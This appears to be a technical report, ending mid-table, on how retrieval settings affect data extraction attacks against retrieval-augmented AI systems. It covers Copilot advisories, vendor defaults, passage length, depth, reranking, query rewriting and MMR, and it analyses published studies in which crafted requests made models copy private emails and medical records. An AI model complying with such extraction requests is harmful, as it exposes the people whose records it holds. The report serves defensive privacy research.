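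Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Its advisory, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), describes a "command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Customers did not have to install anything, and there was no evidence of malicious use. Aim Labs also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but adds that Copilot's default configuration had very likely put most organisations at risk. Aim sells a product meant to protect against flaws of this kind, so it has some interest in presenting the risk as widespread.

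Microsoft has since published two more advisories on Copilot, both titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The first, dated 7 May, covers CVE-2026-26129. The second, dated 4 June, covers CVE-2026-42824 and is more detailed. Microsoft again describes a command injection that could disclose information to an unauthorised attacker. The attacker needed no account, but the victim had to take some action. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its score was 6.5. Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the problem and that nobody had exploited it. The advisory doesn't identify the text at risk or the other text in the model's input.

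The fault over labelled emails in January 2026 brings the number of documented problems in Microsoft's Copilot to four. This doesn't show that Copilot leaks more than its rivals. Microsoft, citing transparency, issues public records for flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. A vendor that fixed such flaws without disclosing them would have fewer on record.

None of the four gives a leakage rate, and outsiders can't measure one now. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public database record with data from Microsoft, lists the affected product, Copilot, as an exclusively hosted service. Researchers outside Microsoft therefore can't install the old version and test how the leak changed with the number of retrieved passages.

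### How much text the defaults put before the model

Vendors' documentation gives a rough upper limit on what one question can expose. Cloudflare, which sells a similar search service, says in a note on model limits that the space needed for retrieved text is the maximum number of results multiplied by the passage size.

OpenAI has published the fullest set of defaults. Its *Assistants File Search* describes a developer tool that OpenAI scheduled for closure on 26 August 2026, after moving the tool's features to a newer interface. *Vector Stores*, OpenAI's reference page for the underlying document store, still gives the same passage length and overlap. The table repeats the Amazon Bedrock defaults given earlier. For comparison, the last row shows the settings that *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Irany and Akwafuo, 2026) used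 on Bedrock to answer questions about medical language models.

| Service | Passage length | Overlap | Passages per question | Most retrieved text per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Assistants file search, GPT-4 and o-series models | 800 tokens | 400 tokens | 20 | 16,000 tokens |
| OpenAI Assistants file search, GPT-3.5-turbo | 800 tokens | 400 tokens | 5 | 4,000 tokens |
| OpenAI search interface | 800 tokens | 400 tokens | 10 | 8,000 tokens, returned to the developer's program |
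| Amazon Bedrock, default | About 300 tokens | Cuts fall between sentences | 5 | About 1,500 tokens |
| Amazon Bedrock, Irany and Akwafuo | 300 tokens | 20% | 20 before the final cut | 6,000 tokens before the final cut |

OpenAI's largest default is about 12,000 words of English prose, more than ten times Amazon's, which is about 1,100. Azure AI Search's figure of up to 150 candidate passages per question isn't comparable because it counts passages before the final selection.

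The upper limit is too high when the retrieved passages overlap. If all 20 passages in the first row came from one continuous stretch of a file, each would repeat half of the one before, and the model would receive only 800 + 19 × 400 = 8,400 tokens of different text. If they came from separate places, it would receive the full 16,000. With the same settings, a question about many documents can therefore expose nearly twice as much private text as a question about one.

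OpenAI let customers set passages anywhere from 100 to 4,096 tokens, with an overlap of up to half the passage length, and choose how many passages to return. Customers could also raise the similarity threshold from zero, pick a ranker, and adjust how much keyword matches counted relative to similarity of meaning. Cloudflare's service limits overlap to 30%. On Bedrock, Irany and Akwafuo added a third-party reranker from Cohere to reorder the 20 candidate passages before the best ones went to the model.

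These settings affect each other. With most models, the OpenAI tool limited retrieved text to 16,000 tokens, which its defaults of 20 passages of 800 tokens each fill exactly. If a customer raised the passage length to 4,096 tokens, at most three full passages would fit, however many the customer had requested. If the customer cut the length to 100 tokens and left the number at 20, the tool would supply only 2,000 tokens. A comparison of short and long passages on this tool would therefore also compare different numbers of passages and different amounts of text, unless the tester corrected for both.

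Finished products usually don't disclose how much retrieved text they pass to the model. A GPT's builder chooses its instructions, files and tools, but the search itself is hidden. Qi, Zhang and colleagues extracted 750 words per request, or roughly 1,000 tokens. That is about one-sixteenth of the retrieved text if the GPTs were passing 16,000 tokens to the model, but all of it if they were passing two 500-token passages. The answers would look the same from outside, but an attacker would have far more to gain from a better request in the first case.

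Shen and colleagues tried to work out part of the hidden configuration from network messages. For each GPT, only the contents of the smallest files appeared, up to a combined length of about 100,000 tokens. They concluded that OpenAI processed files in order of size, from smallest to largest, up to a limit. OpenAI had not documented its method, and the behaviour differs greatly from the 16,000-token budget it published for developers. A vendor's consumer product therefore does not necessarily follow the defaults in its developer documentation.

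An operator who builds on OpenAI's tools can learn more than an outsider, because OpenAI lets operators inspect the passages behind each answer. They can therefore measure retrieval coverage and the leak-trigger rate separately on their own documents. These measurements may not stay valid for long. By default, the ranker in file search was set to "auto", which always used OpenAI's latest version, so the order of the passages could change without any action by the operator. An operator who instead chose the fixed version dated 21 August 2024 could at least repeat a test with the same ranker.

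## The length and number of retrieved passages

The amount of private text the model can receive for a single question differs more than tenfold between vendors' default settings. The difference comes from the length of each passage and the number of passages the search returns. Lowering either one reduces the total, but experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much this reduces leakage.

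### The most that one answer can copy

Call the passage length L, in tokens, and the retrieval depth k. The total retrieved text is then k × L. A model can't copy a passage it never received, and it can't write past the longest answer the system allows, so

tokens copied in one answer ≤ the smaller of k × L and A

where A is the limit on answer length. Eight passages of 512 tokens make 4,096 tokens. If A is 1,000, one answer can reproduce at most about a quarter of that. Raising k from 8 to 20 would leave the limit for one answer at 1,000 tokens, although the model would have more private text to choose from.

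The bound applies only to verbatim leakage. A short answer can summarize facts from all the retrieved passages, and the sentence about Maria Keller's operation is only 15 words long. A low limit on answer length therefore slows someone copying a licensed database far more than it protects Keller.

When passages overlap, as they do with OpenAI's defaults, k passages of L tokens from one continuous stretch of a file contain less than k × L tokens of distinct text. If neighbouring passages share o tokens, the total is L + (k − 1) × (L − o). Eight passages of 512 tokens therefore contain 3,200 tokens of distinct text if they overlap by a quarter, and 2,304 if they overlap by half.

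Overlap also gives private text more ways into the prompt, since the search needs to return only one of the passages that contain it. Without overlap, a cut could split the Keller sentence, leaving her name in one passage and her diagnosis in the next. An overlap longer than the sentence guarantees that at least one passage holds all of it. Engineers add overlap to keep useful sentences whole, because a sentence cut in two is hard to find and hard to answer from.

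The same total can come in very different shapes. This table compares two ways of filling 4,096 tokens.

| | One passage of 4,096 tokens | Eight passages of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total retrieved text | 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Different text, with an overlap of a half | 4,096 tokens | 2,304 to 4,096 tokens |
| Places in the collection it can come from | 1 | Up to 8 |
| Breaks between passages | 0 | 7 |
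| Most passages that 200 requests can retrieve | 200 | 1,600 |
| Text in 100 leaked passages | 409,600 tokens | 51,200 tokens |

In ordinary use, the length and number of passages affect whose private text reaches the model. If the firm in the parental-leave example kept all its personnel minutes in one file, a 4,096-token passage would hold six or seven sets of minutes, and a single paragraph about parental leave could cause all of them to be retrieved. With eight 512-token passages, each would have to match the question on its own, so the retrieved text would be closer to the subject, but it could come from eight different files.

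The last row shows that published counts of leaked passages can mislead. A hundred leaked passages can be as long as several novels or one short novel, depending on L.

### A laboratory test of passage length

Qi, Zhang and colleagues, who reported the March 2024 attack on GPTs, also ran the most direct test of passage length. They built their own retrieval system, which let them change one setting at a time. Its knowledge base was the 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles that they later loaded into a GPT. The system searched with BM25, a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and uses no embedding model.

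The researchers based their requests on 230 long questions from WikiQA, a public question set from 2015. They wanted old questions to mimic an attacker who knows nothing about a collection and so can't ask about its contents. The experiments on passages used Mistral-Instruct-7b, a small open-weight model from 2023.

The researchers retrieved one, two, four or eight passages and tried six passage lengths for each number. The total length ranged from 128 to 4,096 tokens in every case, so a single passage had 128 to 4,096 tokens, while each of eight passages had 16 to 512. They then counted how many characters of the retrieved text the answer reproduced in unbroken runs.

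Longer passages led to more copied text at every depth, and more passages did so at every length, as expected given that the model had more to copy. But k × L alone doesn't determine leakage for this model, because a few long passages leaked more than many short ones with the same total length. The model copied clearly more from one passage of 4,096 tokens than from eight passages of 512.

The researchers also varied where they split documents into passages. By default, they split after a fixed number of tokens, which often broke a sentence in two. The alternative was to split only at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. The model copied more when passages were made of whole sentences, in all four combinations of retrieval depth and passage length that they tried.

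### Whether coherence explains the result

Qi, Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to coherence. The model can follow a long passage from one sentence to the next, while eight short passages jump between subjects. They also noticed that when a passage stopped mid-sentence, the model tended to write its own continuation instead of copying the next passage.

That last observation suggests a narrower explanation: broken ends disrupt copying. Eight passages have seven breaks between them, and the model may depart from the text at each one. The experiment with whole sentences supports this, because it moved the cuts while keeping the depth and the maximum length the same. It doesn't show that a complete 512-token passage is harder to copy than a complete 4,096-token one. A better test would give the model a long article in one piece and then the same article as eight consecutive pieces,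 so only the breaks differed. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

Several other differences between the two arrangements could have contributed to the gap. By default, passages were 256 tokens long and each overlapped the next by half. If the researchers kept the same proportional overlap for 512-token passages, eight consecutive passages from one article would contain little more than half as much distinct text as a single long passage.

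The articles were also rather short for this test, averaging about 1,350 words, or roughly 1,800 tokens. If the software cut each article separately, few passages could have reached 4,096 tokens, and the long passages leaked more despite being shorter than their nominal size. If it joined the articles before cutting, a 4,096-token passage would usually have covered two or more unrelated subjects, and coherence would be a poor explanation for its higher leakage.

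The paper's default limit on answers is 512 tokens. Under that limit, an answer could copy the first 512-token passage and end before reaching a break, so breaks could not explain the gap. The amount copied kept rising as passages grew longer, which suggests that the researchers raised the limit for longer passages, but they don't report doing so.

Counting characters in unbroken runs may also give long passages higher scores. Suppose an answer reproduces all eight passages but puts a heading before each. If only the longest run counts, the answer scores no higher than a copy of one passage. Adding all the runs together removes this bias.

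A count of copied characters also rises when there is more text to copy. A model that reproduces a tenth of a 4,096-token passage has copied about 410 tokens, while one that reproduces half of a 256-token passage has copied 128. The first model scores about three times as high, but the second is much more likely to have revealed any particular sentence in its passage.

The evidence is good that clean sentence endings made copying easier for this model, but much weaker that passage length mattered apart from where the breaks fell. Either effect may be small in a stronger model. In the paper's main test, which used one 256-token passage per request, Mistral-Instruct-7b scored 79 out of 100 for similarity between its answers and the retrieved text. Qwen1.5-Chat-72b, which is about ten times as large, scored 99. Coherent passages can't increase copying much in a model that already copies almost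 everything it receives, so on current models two arrangements of passages with the same total length would probably leak similar amounts.

This also means cutting sentences in half is a poor way to protect them. It might make a weak model copy less, but a capable model can quote both halves, and the half containing Keller's name and return date is private on its own.

### How leakage changes with depth

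Zeng and colleagues, however, found that raising k from 1 to 4 did not substantially increase leakage. Their laboratory system held either about half a million Enron emails or 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors from the HealthcareMagic collection. Each email or conversation was one passage, so no document was split. The search used an embedding model and returned two passages, except when they varied k. The language models were GPT-3.5-turbo and two chat versions of Llama, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

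The researchers made 250 requests for any stored text and another 250 for particular information, such as phone numbers. They counted the distinct excerpts of at least 20 tokens that exactly matched stored text. For the first set, they also counted the stored texts that an answer closely resembled (a ROUGE-L score above 0.5).

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-turbo when the requests sought any email. The fourth and sixth rows follow from the others by division.

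| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different emails retrieved | 239 | 475 | 921 |
| Different exact excerpts | 118 | 123 | 101 |
| Different near-copies | 121 | 213 | 240 |
| Near-copies as a share of emails retrieved | 51% | 45% | 26% |
| Requests that produced a near-copy | 125 | 120 | 89 |
| Near-copies per successful request | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

In this experiment, the effect on leakage depends on how it is measured. The number of exact excerpts stayed roughly flat, the number of near-copied emails doubled, and near-copies as a share of the emails retrieved halved. Most of the increase in near-copies came between k = 1 and k = 2. The doubling is hard to call insubstantial, though it is much smaller than the nearly fourfold increase in emails retrieved.

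The last two rows show that with four emails in the prompt, fewer requests succeeded, but each success yielded more. The same happened with the 7-billion-parameter Llama. As k rose from 1 to 4, its successful requests fell from 83 to 50, while its near-copies rose from 79 to 127.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models could not handle so much text and usually copied part of just one retrieved document. The fall in successful requests fits the first claim, but the second is harder to reconcile with 2.7 near-copies per successful request, unless the measure counted some emails twice. It may have done so in some cases, because an email and a reply that quotes it can both resemble the same copied text.

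The effect of depth on leaks of particular information depended on the collection. On the Enron emails, GPT-3.5-turbo leaked 200 items such as phone numbers and email addresses at k = 1, 224 at k = 2 and 147 at k = 4. Another run at k = 2 produced 205 items, but the fall to 147 is too large to be explained by noise of that size. Retrieving more emails seemed to protect contact details in this case.

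On the medical conversations, by contrast, the smaller Llama leaked more of the targeted information as k rose. *ALDEN* (2026), a more recent attack paper, found the same pattern with that model on health data, where counts of leaked text increased as k went from 1 to 9 across 250 requests. One likely reason for the difference from Enron is that a search for a common disease finds many relevant patients, so each extra passage gives the model another case to copy. In Enron, an email ranked fourth for a phrase about phone numbers may not contain a phone number.

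### When every retrieved passage has to leak

In a March 2026 test by Huang and colleagues, retrieving more passages appears to reduce leakage dramatically. They varied k in a small retrieval system of five documents, using 30 requests per run and five models much newer than those of Zeng and colleagues. They again measured both any extraction and complete extraction.

| Model | Share of requests that revealed | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
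|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | At least one retrieved document | 94.4% | 91.1% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Every retrieved document | 94.4% | 20.0% | 5.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | At least one retrieved document | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Every retrieved document | 97.8% | 27.8% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-plus (same result for each) | At least one retrieved document | 80% | 80% | 80% |
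| DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-plus (same result for each) | Every retrieved document | 80% | 0% | 0% |

At k = 4, MiniMax-M2.5 leaked something in every trial but the whole retrieved set in only 5.6% of them.

Complete extraction becomes harder by definition as k grows, because the answer has to include more documents to count. Suppose each retrieved document has a chance p of appearing in the answer, independently of the rest. Then

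chance that all k leak = p^k

chance that at least one leaks = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each retrieved document leaks independently with probability p = 90%, the chance that all of them leak falls from 90% with one document to 66% with four and 35% with ten, while the chance that at least one leaks rises towards 100%. Both measures change even though the model is no more or less likely to leak any given document.

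However, the definition accounts for only a small part of the fall in the table. For MiniMax-M2.5, p was 94.4% at k = 1, so the formula predicts complete extraction of about 80% at k = 4, but the observed rate was 5.6%. For the models that scored 80% at k = 1, the formula predicts 64% at k = 2, but they scored zero. The documents evidently did not leak independently. When the prompt contained more than one, these models usually revealed only some of them.

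These results depended heavily on how the requests were worded. At k = 2, a different wording raised complete extraction from 0% to 92% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 100% on Qwen3.5-plus and from 20% to 95% on MiniMax-M2.7. The models could therefore reveal both documents, but the original requests mostly failed to make them do so. Even a second retry with the original wording raised MiniMax-M2.7 from 21% to 36%. The low figures at k = 4 come from the weaker original wording, so they are not reliable evidence that retrieving more passages protects the documents.

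Zhang and colleagues also found in their LeakDojo tests that leakage depended on the attack. With DeepSeek-V3 on the Enron emails, one attack achieved cumulative leakage of only 6.8%, while another reached 64.4%.

Tests on the five-document system also can't show whether greater depth increases the total number of documents that leak. Over 30 requests, the search retrieved all five documents even at k = 1, so greater depth couldn't add any new ones. MiniMax-M2.5 leaked five different documents at both k = 1 and k = 4. The reported leakage still fell from 16.7% to 4.2%, because it is calculated as a share of the most documents the search could have returned (30 × k).

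### How much of the conflict remains

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from measuring leakage in different units, so their findings can all be true of the same system. Qi, Zhang and colleagues counted characters per answer, Zeng and colleagues counted distinct emails and excerpts over a series of requests, and Huang and colleagues counted the requests that revealed at least one document and those that revealed all of them. An answer that copies two and a half emails out of four contains more characters than one that copies a single email. It also adds more emails to the attacker's total, but it does not count as complete extraction.

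Two differences remain. On the older models, extra passages made some requests fail outright, and on Enron they reduced the number of contact details that leaked. Both may have happened because the models struggled with long inputs. In the LeakDojo tests by Zhang and colleagues, the search most likely passed five emails to the model each time. Gemini-3-flash had no visible trouble with that many, leaking nearly every Enron email that their strongest attack retrieved.

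When a model copies whatever it receives, retrieval depth affects leakage only by changing what the search returns. For example, alongside their document system, Huang and colleagues tested agents that each held 200 records of earlier use. All five models revealed every retrieved record at every depth tested.

| Agent with 200 stored records, 30 requests | k | Different records leaked | Share of the most possible |
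|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1 | 25 | 83% |
| Shopping | 3 | 57 | 63% |
| Shopping | 5 | 83 | 55% |
| Healthcare | 2 | 34 | 57% |
| Healthcare | 4 | 55 | 46% |
| Healthcare | 6 | 68 | 38% |

When the shopping agent retrieved five times as many records per request, it leaked 3.3 times as many. The increase was smaller than fivefold because different requests retrieved some of the same records, which also lowered the percentage. Agent memory differs from a company document collection, and in a store of 200 records, requests soon stop retrieving new ones. In a much larger collection with varied requests, the number of leaked passages would probably rise almost in proportion to k.

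The number of retrieved passages also differs between published attacks, which makes their headline rates hard to compare. Qi, Sahu and colleagues list the settings of earlier extraction studies in their benchmark, including depths of 2, 3 and 20 passages. In another study, the search found 16 passages and a reranker cut them to 4.

### Passage length on current models

No controlled test of passage length on a current model has come to light. The nearest thing is the comparison of storage formats by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, which used the Enron emails and the HealthcareMagic conversations. In one version of each collection, every email or conversation was a single passage. In another, the researchers joined the records end to end and cut the result into passages of a fixed length with an overlap of 20%. (A version that stored single facts exposed the most private information per token.)

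A simple count of leaked passages would have been unfair to one format or another, so they used a measure that takes account of length:

private items retrieved ÷ total tokens retrieved

The private items were the same in every version. Fixed-length passages scored lowest for all six attacks on both collections. The researchers attribute this to cutting, which breaks up continuous accounts, and to overlap, which makes the search return the same text more than once.

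This agrees with the earlier finding that intact text is easier to extract, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Switching from whole records to fixed-length passages also changed the boundaries and the overlap, and the comparison used only one fixed length. It measured what the search returned, so it doesn't show how much of that text a model would have put in its answer.

Part of the apparent protection also comes from duplicated text. A token that appears twice in the prompt counts twice in the denominator, but the repetition adds nothing to the numerator. An operator could improve this score by increasing the overlap between passages, without removing any private items from the prompt, and would pay to process the duplicates.

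The researchers' method of building fixed-length passages suggests a risk that a per-token average doesn't measure. When software joins records before cutting them, one passage can hold the end of one patient's conversation and the beginning of another's. A question about the first patient's condition then also retrieves an unrelated part of the second patient's record. Processing each record separately avoids this, even if long records still need cutting.

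### What short passages and low depth cost

Reducing k × L can make answers worse. In *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy and usefulness in answers to open-ended medical questions, retrieving three passages instead of one raised GPT-5-nano's usefulness score from 4.30 to 4.88 and increased leakage only moderately.

Limiting the length of the answer made a much larger difference. With all the retrieved text still in the prompt, a 100-word limit cut the leakage rate from 54.6% to 14.8%. Usefulness was 4.53, better than the 4.30 for a single passage with no word limit. Leakage and usefulness were both higher at 300 and 500 words than at 100. The paper concludes that leakage arises mainly when the model writes its answer rather than when it reads the passages.

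For ordinary questions, that is a strong case for asking for shorter answers before reducing k, but it is weaker against a determined attacker. A model may ignore a word limit that appears only in its prompt, but an attacker can't use a prompt to override software that stops the answer after a fixed number of tokens. Even a strict limit applies to each answer separately, so someone who can send hundreds of requests can still collect a lot of text. The paper also tested only one to three passages, while defaults range from 5 to 20, so its result doesn't show what the fourth or the twentieth passage adds to either score.

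There seems to be no comparable measurement of how passage length affects answer quality. *Confundo* (2026), a paper about planting false documents, reports that 128-token passages worked well in its experiments and that engineers often prefer small passages because they keep any one entry from holding too much information. It doesn't measure how answer quality changes with length well enough to settle the question. Common settings are longer. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists defaults and recommendations between 500 and 1,024 tokens at Google, Microsoft and LlamaIndex, a widely used toolkit for building retrieval systems.

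Short passages are likely to separate related information. A passage of 128 tokens is about 95 words. In the parental-leave example, the rule on notice might be in one passage and the exception for premature births in the next, and an assistant that retrieved only the first would give some parents a confident wrong answer. Operators tend to make up for this by retrieving more passages. An operator who cuts passage length from 512 tokens to 128 and raises k from 5 to 20 still puts 2,560 tokens in the prompt, but those tokens can now come from 20 files instead of 5.

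## Ranking, reranking and query rewriting

Passage length and retrieval depth determine how much text the model receives, and ranking determines which text. Two systems with the same length and depth can therefore expose different private passages.

### Selecting, reordering and cutting

A search selects candidate passages, a reranker reorders them, and the system may then shorten the list. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a search that returns about 50 candidates and a reranker that keeps three or five. The reranker processes the question and a passage together, whereas an embedding model turns each into a vector separately. Processing them together estimates relevance better but takes longer, so the reranker works only on the candidates.

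Here are ten candidate passages for the question about parental leave, with invented scores. Passage D is the minutes that contain Maria Keller's diagnosis. Passage H, from another meeting, describes a colleague's request for leave after a bereavement.

| Passage | Search score | Search rank | Reranker score | Reranker rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Handbook: weeks of parental leave | 0.82 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
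| B. Handbook: how to apply | 0.74 | 2 | 0.55 | 4 |
| C. Handbook: pay during leave | 0.66 | 3 | 0.31 | 6 |
| D. Minutes: new notice period, Keller's diagnosis | 0.45 | 4 | 0.88 | 2 |
| E. Handbook: holidays | 0.43 | 5 | 0.12 | 8 |
| F. Handbook: sick leave | 0.41 | 6 | 0.15 | 7 |
| G. Handbook: notice for premature births | 0.40 | 7 | 0.79 | 3 |
| H. Minutes: a colleague's bereavement | 0.38 | 8 | 0.47 | 5 |
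| I. Handbook: travel expenses | 0.22 | 9 | 0.04 | 9 |
| J. Handbook: car park | 0.15 | 10 | 0.02 | 10 |

The reranker works well. It moves D up because D states the newest notice period, and it also moves up the exception for premature births, which the search had ranked seventh. The effect on private text depends on where the system cuts off the ranked list.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | Private passages |
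|---|---|---|
| Search keeps five | A, B, C, D, E | D |
| Search keeps five, reranker reorders them | A, D, B, C, E | D |
| Search finds ten, reranker keeps five | A, D, G, B, H | D and H |
| Search keeps three | A, B, C | None |
| Search finds ten, reranker keeps three | A, D, G | D |

Reordering five passages leaves the same five in the input. The new order might affect which of them the model copies, but the input contains Keller's diagnosis either way. Reranking changes the text available to copy only when it changes which passages are kept. Here, an operator who had lowered the depth to three to keep the minutes out would let them back in by adding a good reranker. With other scores, reranking could instead remove confidential passages, since relevance and confidentiality are separate properties.

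### What adding a reranker did in LeakDojo

Zhang and colleagues tested a retrieval system with search alone, then added a reranker, a query rewriter and a summariser one at a time. They ran these four pipelines with six models on three of their collections (SciFact, NFCorpus and FiQA), for a total of 72 runs. The table averages the six models' results for the first three pipelines.

| Collection and measure | Search alone | With reranker | With reranker and rewriter |
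|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, retrieval coverage | 82.8% | 82.6% | 79.3% |
| SciFact, cumulative leakage | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| NFCorpus, retrieval coverage | 51.9% | 51.7% | 69.4% |
| NFCorpus, cumulative leakage | 11.5% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| FiQA, retrieval coverage | 86.6% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| FiQA, cumulative leakage | 24.7% | 20.1% | 17.6% |

They found no significant correlation between the reranker and cumulative leakage (r = −0.186, p = 0.117), and they call the changes tiny. If the reranker had no effect, about 12% of such experiments would still show a correlation at least this strong. If the 72 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for r would be about −0.40 to +0.05, so the data are compatible with no effect but also with a moderate reduction in leakage.

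The published correlation also includes the effects of other components. It matches a comparison of the 18 runs without a reranker against all 54 runs with one, but 36 of those 54 also had a rewriter, and 18 of those 36 also had a summariser, which cut leakage sharply. If search alone is compared only with search plus a reranker, r shrinks to about −0.08, and average leakage is 14.0% without the reranker and 12.3% with it.

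A small effect is hard to detect even in the cleaner comparison, because leakage with search alone ranged from 0.3% to 48.0% depending on the model and the collection. Comparing each model with itself on the same collection removes most of that spread. With the reranker, leakage fell in 12 of the 18 pairs, rose in four and stayed the same in two, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.045. The same data can therefore give either "no significant link" or a barely significant one, depending on the test. Neither result deserves much weight, because nearly all of the fall comes from FiQA, where all six models leaked less with the reranker (DeepSeek-V3 went from 32.7% to 21.0%). Those six results are not independent, since the models used the same search results.

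Other runs by Zhang and colleagues suggest that whether reranking raises or lowers leakage depends on the attack. On NFCorpus, with eight models, the reranker raised average leakage from 39.9% to 44.3% for one attack and from 9.3% to 11.8% for another, both of which adapt to earlier answers. For a third attack, leakage fell from 49.0% to 47.4%.

The effects may have been small partly because the reranker ordered passages much as the search did. Both used models from the same family, BGE, and the candidate list was short. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studied answer quality rather than leakage, also found that reranking made little measurable difference. It suggests this may be because the reranker's scores were closely related to those of the original search and because there were too few passages for reordering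 to matter much. It warns against concluding that reranking is generally ineffective. A stronger reranker choosing five passages from 50 could replace all of the search's top five, and LeakDojo's results provide little evidence of what would happen then.

### An earlier test that only reordered

Zeng and colleagues concluded in 2024 that reranking had almost no protective effect. Their test used the smaller Llama model with two retrieved passages. The reranker could only change the order of those two passages, and the number of different passages retrieved was the same with and without it.

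| Requests and collection (250 requests each) | What the test counted | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text, medical conversations | Near-copies | 114 | 115 |
| Any text, Enron emails | Near-copies | 112 | 93 |
| Particular diseases, medical conversations | Targeted items | 89 | 98 |
| Contact details, Enron emails | Targeted items | 100 | 86 |

With a reranker, leakage fell somewhat on Enron and rose slightly on the medical conversations. The Enron falls look more like noise than protection, because elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same set-up without a reranker produced 107 contact details in one run and 80 in another. That gap is wider than the Enron fall from 100 to 86.

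This result agrees with LeakDojo's but adds less than it seems to. Swapping two passages did little to stop an old 7-billion-parameter model from copying them. The test can't show what reranking does when it changes which passages are kept, because here it changed only their order.

### Query rewriting

A query rewriter runs before the search, so it can change the whole candidate list. In LeakDojo, GPT-4.1-mini turned each message into several searches. Its instructions required at least one rewording, one narrower sub-question and one search from an opposing point of view.

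That variety helps with vague questions, but it can bring in private text the user had no interest in. For the question about parental leave, a search from an opposing point of view might be "reasons for refusing parental leave". The handbook may not cover that, but the personnel minutes may well name someone whose request the firm refused.

Adding the rewriter raised average retrieval coverage from 72.8% to 79.3% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst collections from 32 percentage points to 20. Most of the increase came from NFCorpus, and coverage on SciFact fell a little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rewriter makes attacks easier, because even badly designed requests then retrieve many different passages.

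Zeng and colleagues offer a possible mechanism, which is that the fixed instruction in an extraction request also goes into the search. In their tests, a long instruction cut the number of different medical conversations retrieved from 442 to 266, presumably because it gave all the requests similar embeddings. A rewriter that leaves the instruction out of its searches would prevent this drop. The request could still extract data, however, because in LeakDojo the answering model still receives the user's original message.

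Higher coverage did not lead to more leakage. Average cumulative leakage fell from 12.3% to 11.8% after the rewriter was added, because the leak-trigger rate fell from 38.8% to 35.8%. On FiQA, coverage rose by 5 points while leakage fell by 2.5 points. These models often refused or ignored the instruction to copy. A model that copied everything it received would probably have leaked more as coverage rose.

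Query rewriting does not always help attackers. In the runs with eight models on NFCorpus, the rewriter lowered average coverage from 37.5% to 30.3% for an attack that uses a fixed list of requests. For an attack that builds each request from earlier answers, it lowered coverage from 46.3% to 29.5% and leakage from 44.3% to 28.5%. The component test on the same collection, however, had shown a rise of nearly 18 points. An attack that depends on the exact wording of its searches probably loses precision when another model rewords them, as happened with the agents that Zang and colleagues tested. An operator would therefore have to test a rewriter on the actual system to find out whether it helps or hinders an attack.

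### Maximal marginal relevance

Ordinary nearest-neighbour search takes the k passages closest to the question, even if they all contain nearly the same thing. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998, builds the list one passage at a time and penalises repetition. At each step it adds the candidate d with the highest value of

λ × sim(q, d) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

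Here q is the question, sim is the similarity score, and the maximum is taken over the passages s already on the list. λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the penalty vanishes and MMR is the same as nearest-neighbour search. Lower values give more weight to variety.

Suppose MMR has already picked passage A in the parental-leave example, and λ is 0.5. Passage B, the handbook's page on how to apply, scores 0.74 against the question, but its similarity to A is 0.90, so its MMR score is 0.37 − 0.45 = −0.08. Passage D, the minutes containing Keller's diagnosis, scores only 0.45 against the question, but its similarity to A is 0.40, so its MMR score is 0.225 − 0.20 = 0.025. D therefore ranks above B. Private text in an unusual document can rank higher under MMR because it is less similar to the passages already picked.

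Zhang and colleagues found less leakage with maximal marginal relevance (MMR) than with nearest-neighbour search, though they describe the difference as slight. They hypothesise that nearest-neighbour search tends to retrieve highly overlapping passages, while MMR reduces the "redundant exposure of sensitive information".

This explanation doesn't fit the main measure, cumulative leakage. It counts each different passage once, so repetition should lower it, and a method that spreads its choices more widely should raise it. The passages also didn't overlap in the usual sense, because each was a complete document or email.

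Several other explanations are possible:

- **Double counting.** If one email quotes another in full and the search returns both, a model that copies the longer one gets credit for leaking two. Nearest-neighbour search would return such pairs more often, so its score would be higher although the attacker learned little more.
- A varied set of passages may be harder for a model to copy, which would lower the leak-trigger rate.
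- MMR looks for variety within one request, but nothing in the formula prevents it from choosing the same unusual passages for many different requests. Coverage over the whole series could then fall.

The first seems likely for the Enron emails, which are full of quoted replies, but less so for scientific abstracts. Separate figures for coverage and the leak-trigger rate, measured after removing near-duplicates from the collection, would resolve most of the uncertainty. Until someone reports them, the difference is too slight, and its explanation too doubtful, to justify choosing MMR for privacy.

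### Similarity thresholds

A reranker or MMR fills every available place in the prompt, even when the remaining passages match the query poorly. A similarity threshold can leave places empty, so it affects leakage more directly.

Zeng and colleagues measured this with a limit on distance, so a lower number is stricter. The table shows their results for the medical conversations. The off-topic requests contained random text from the web, and the targeted ones each named a disease. To measure quality, they gave the system patients' questions from conversations kept out of the knowledge base and compared its answers with the doctors' replies.

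| Largest distance allowed | Near-copies from off-topic requests | Items leaked to targeted requests | Answer quality (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 129 | 122 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 123 | 118 | 0.36 |
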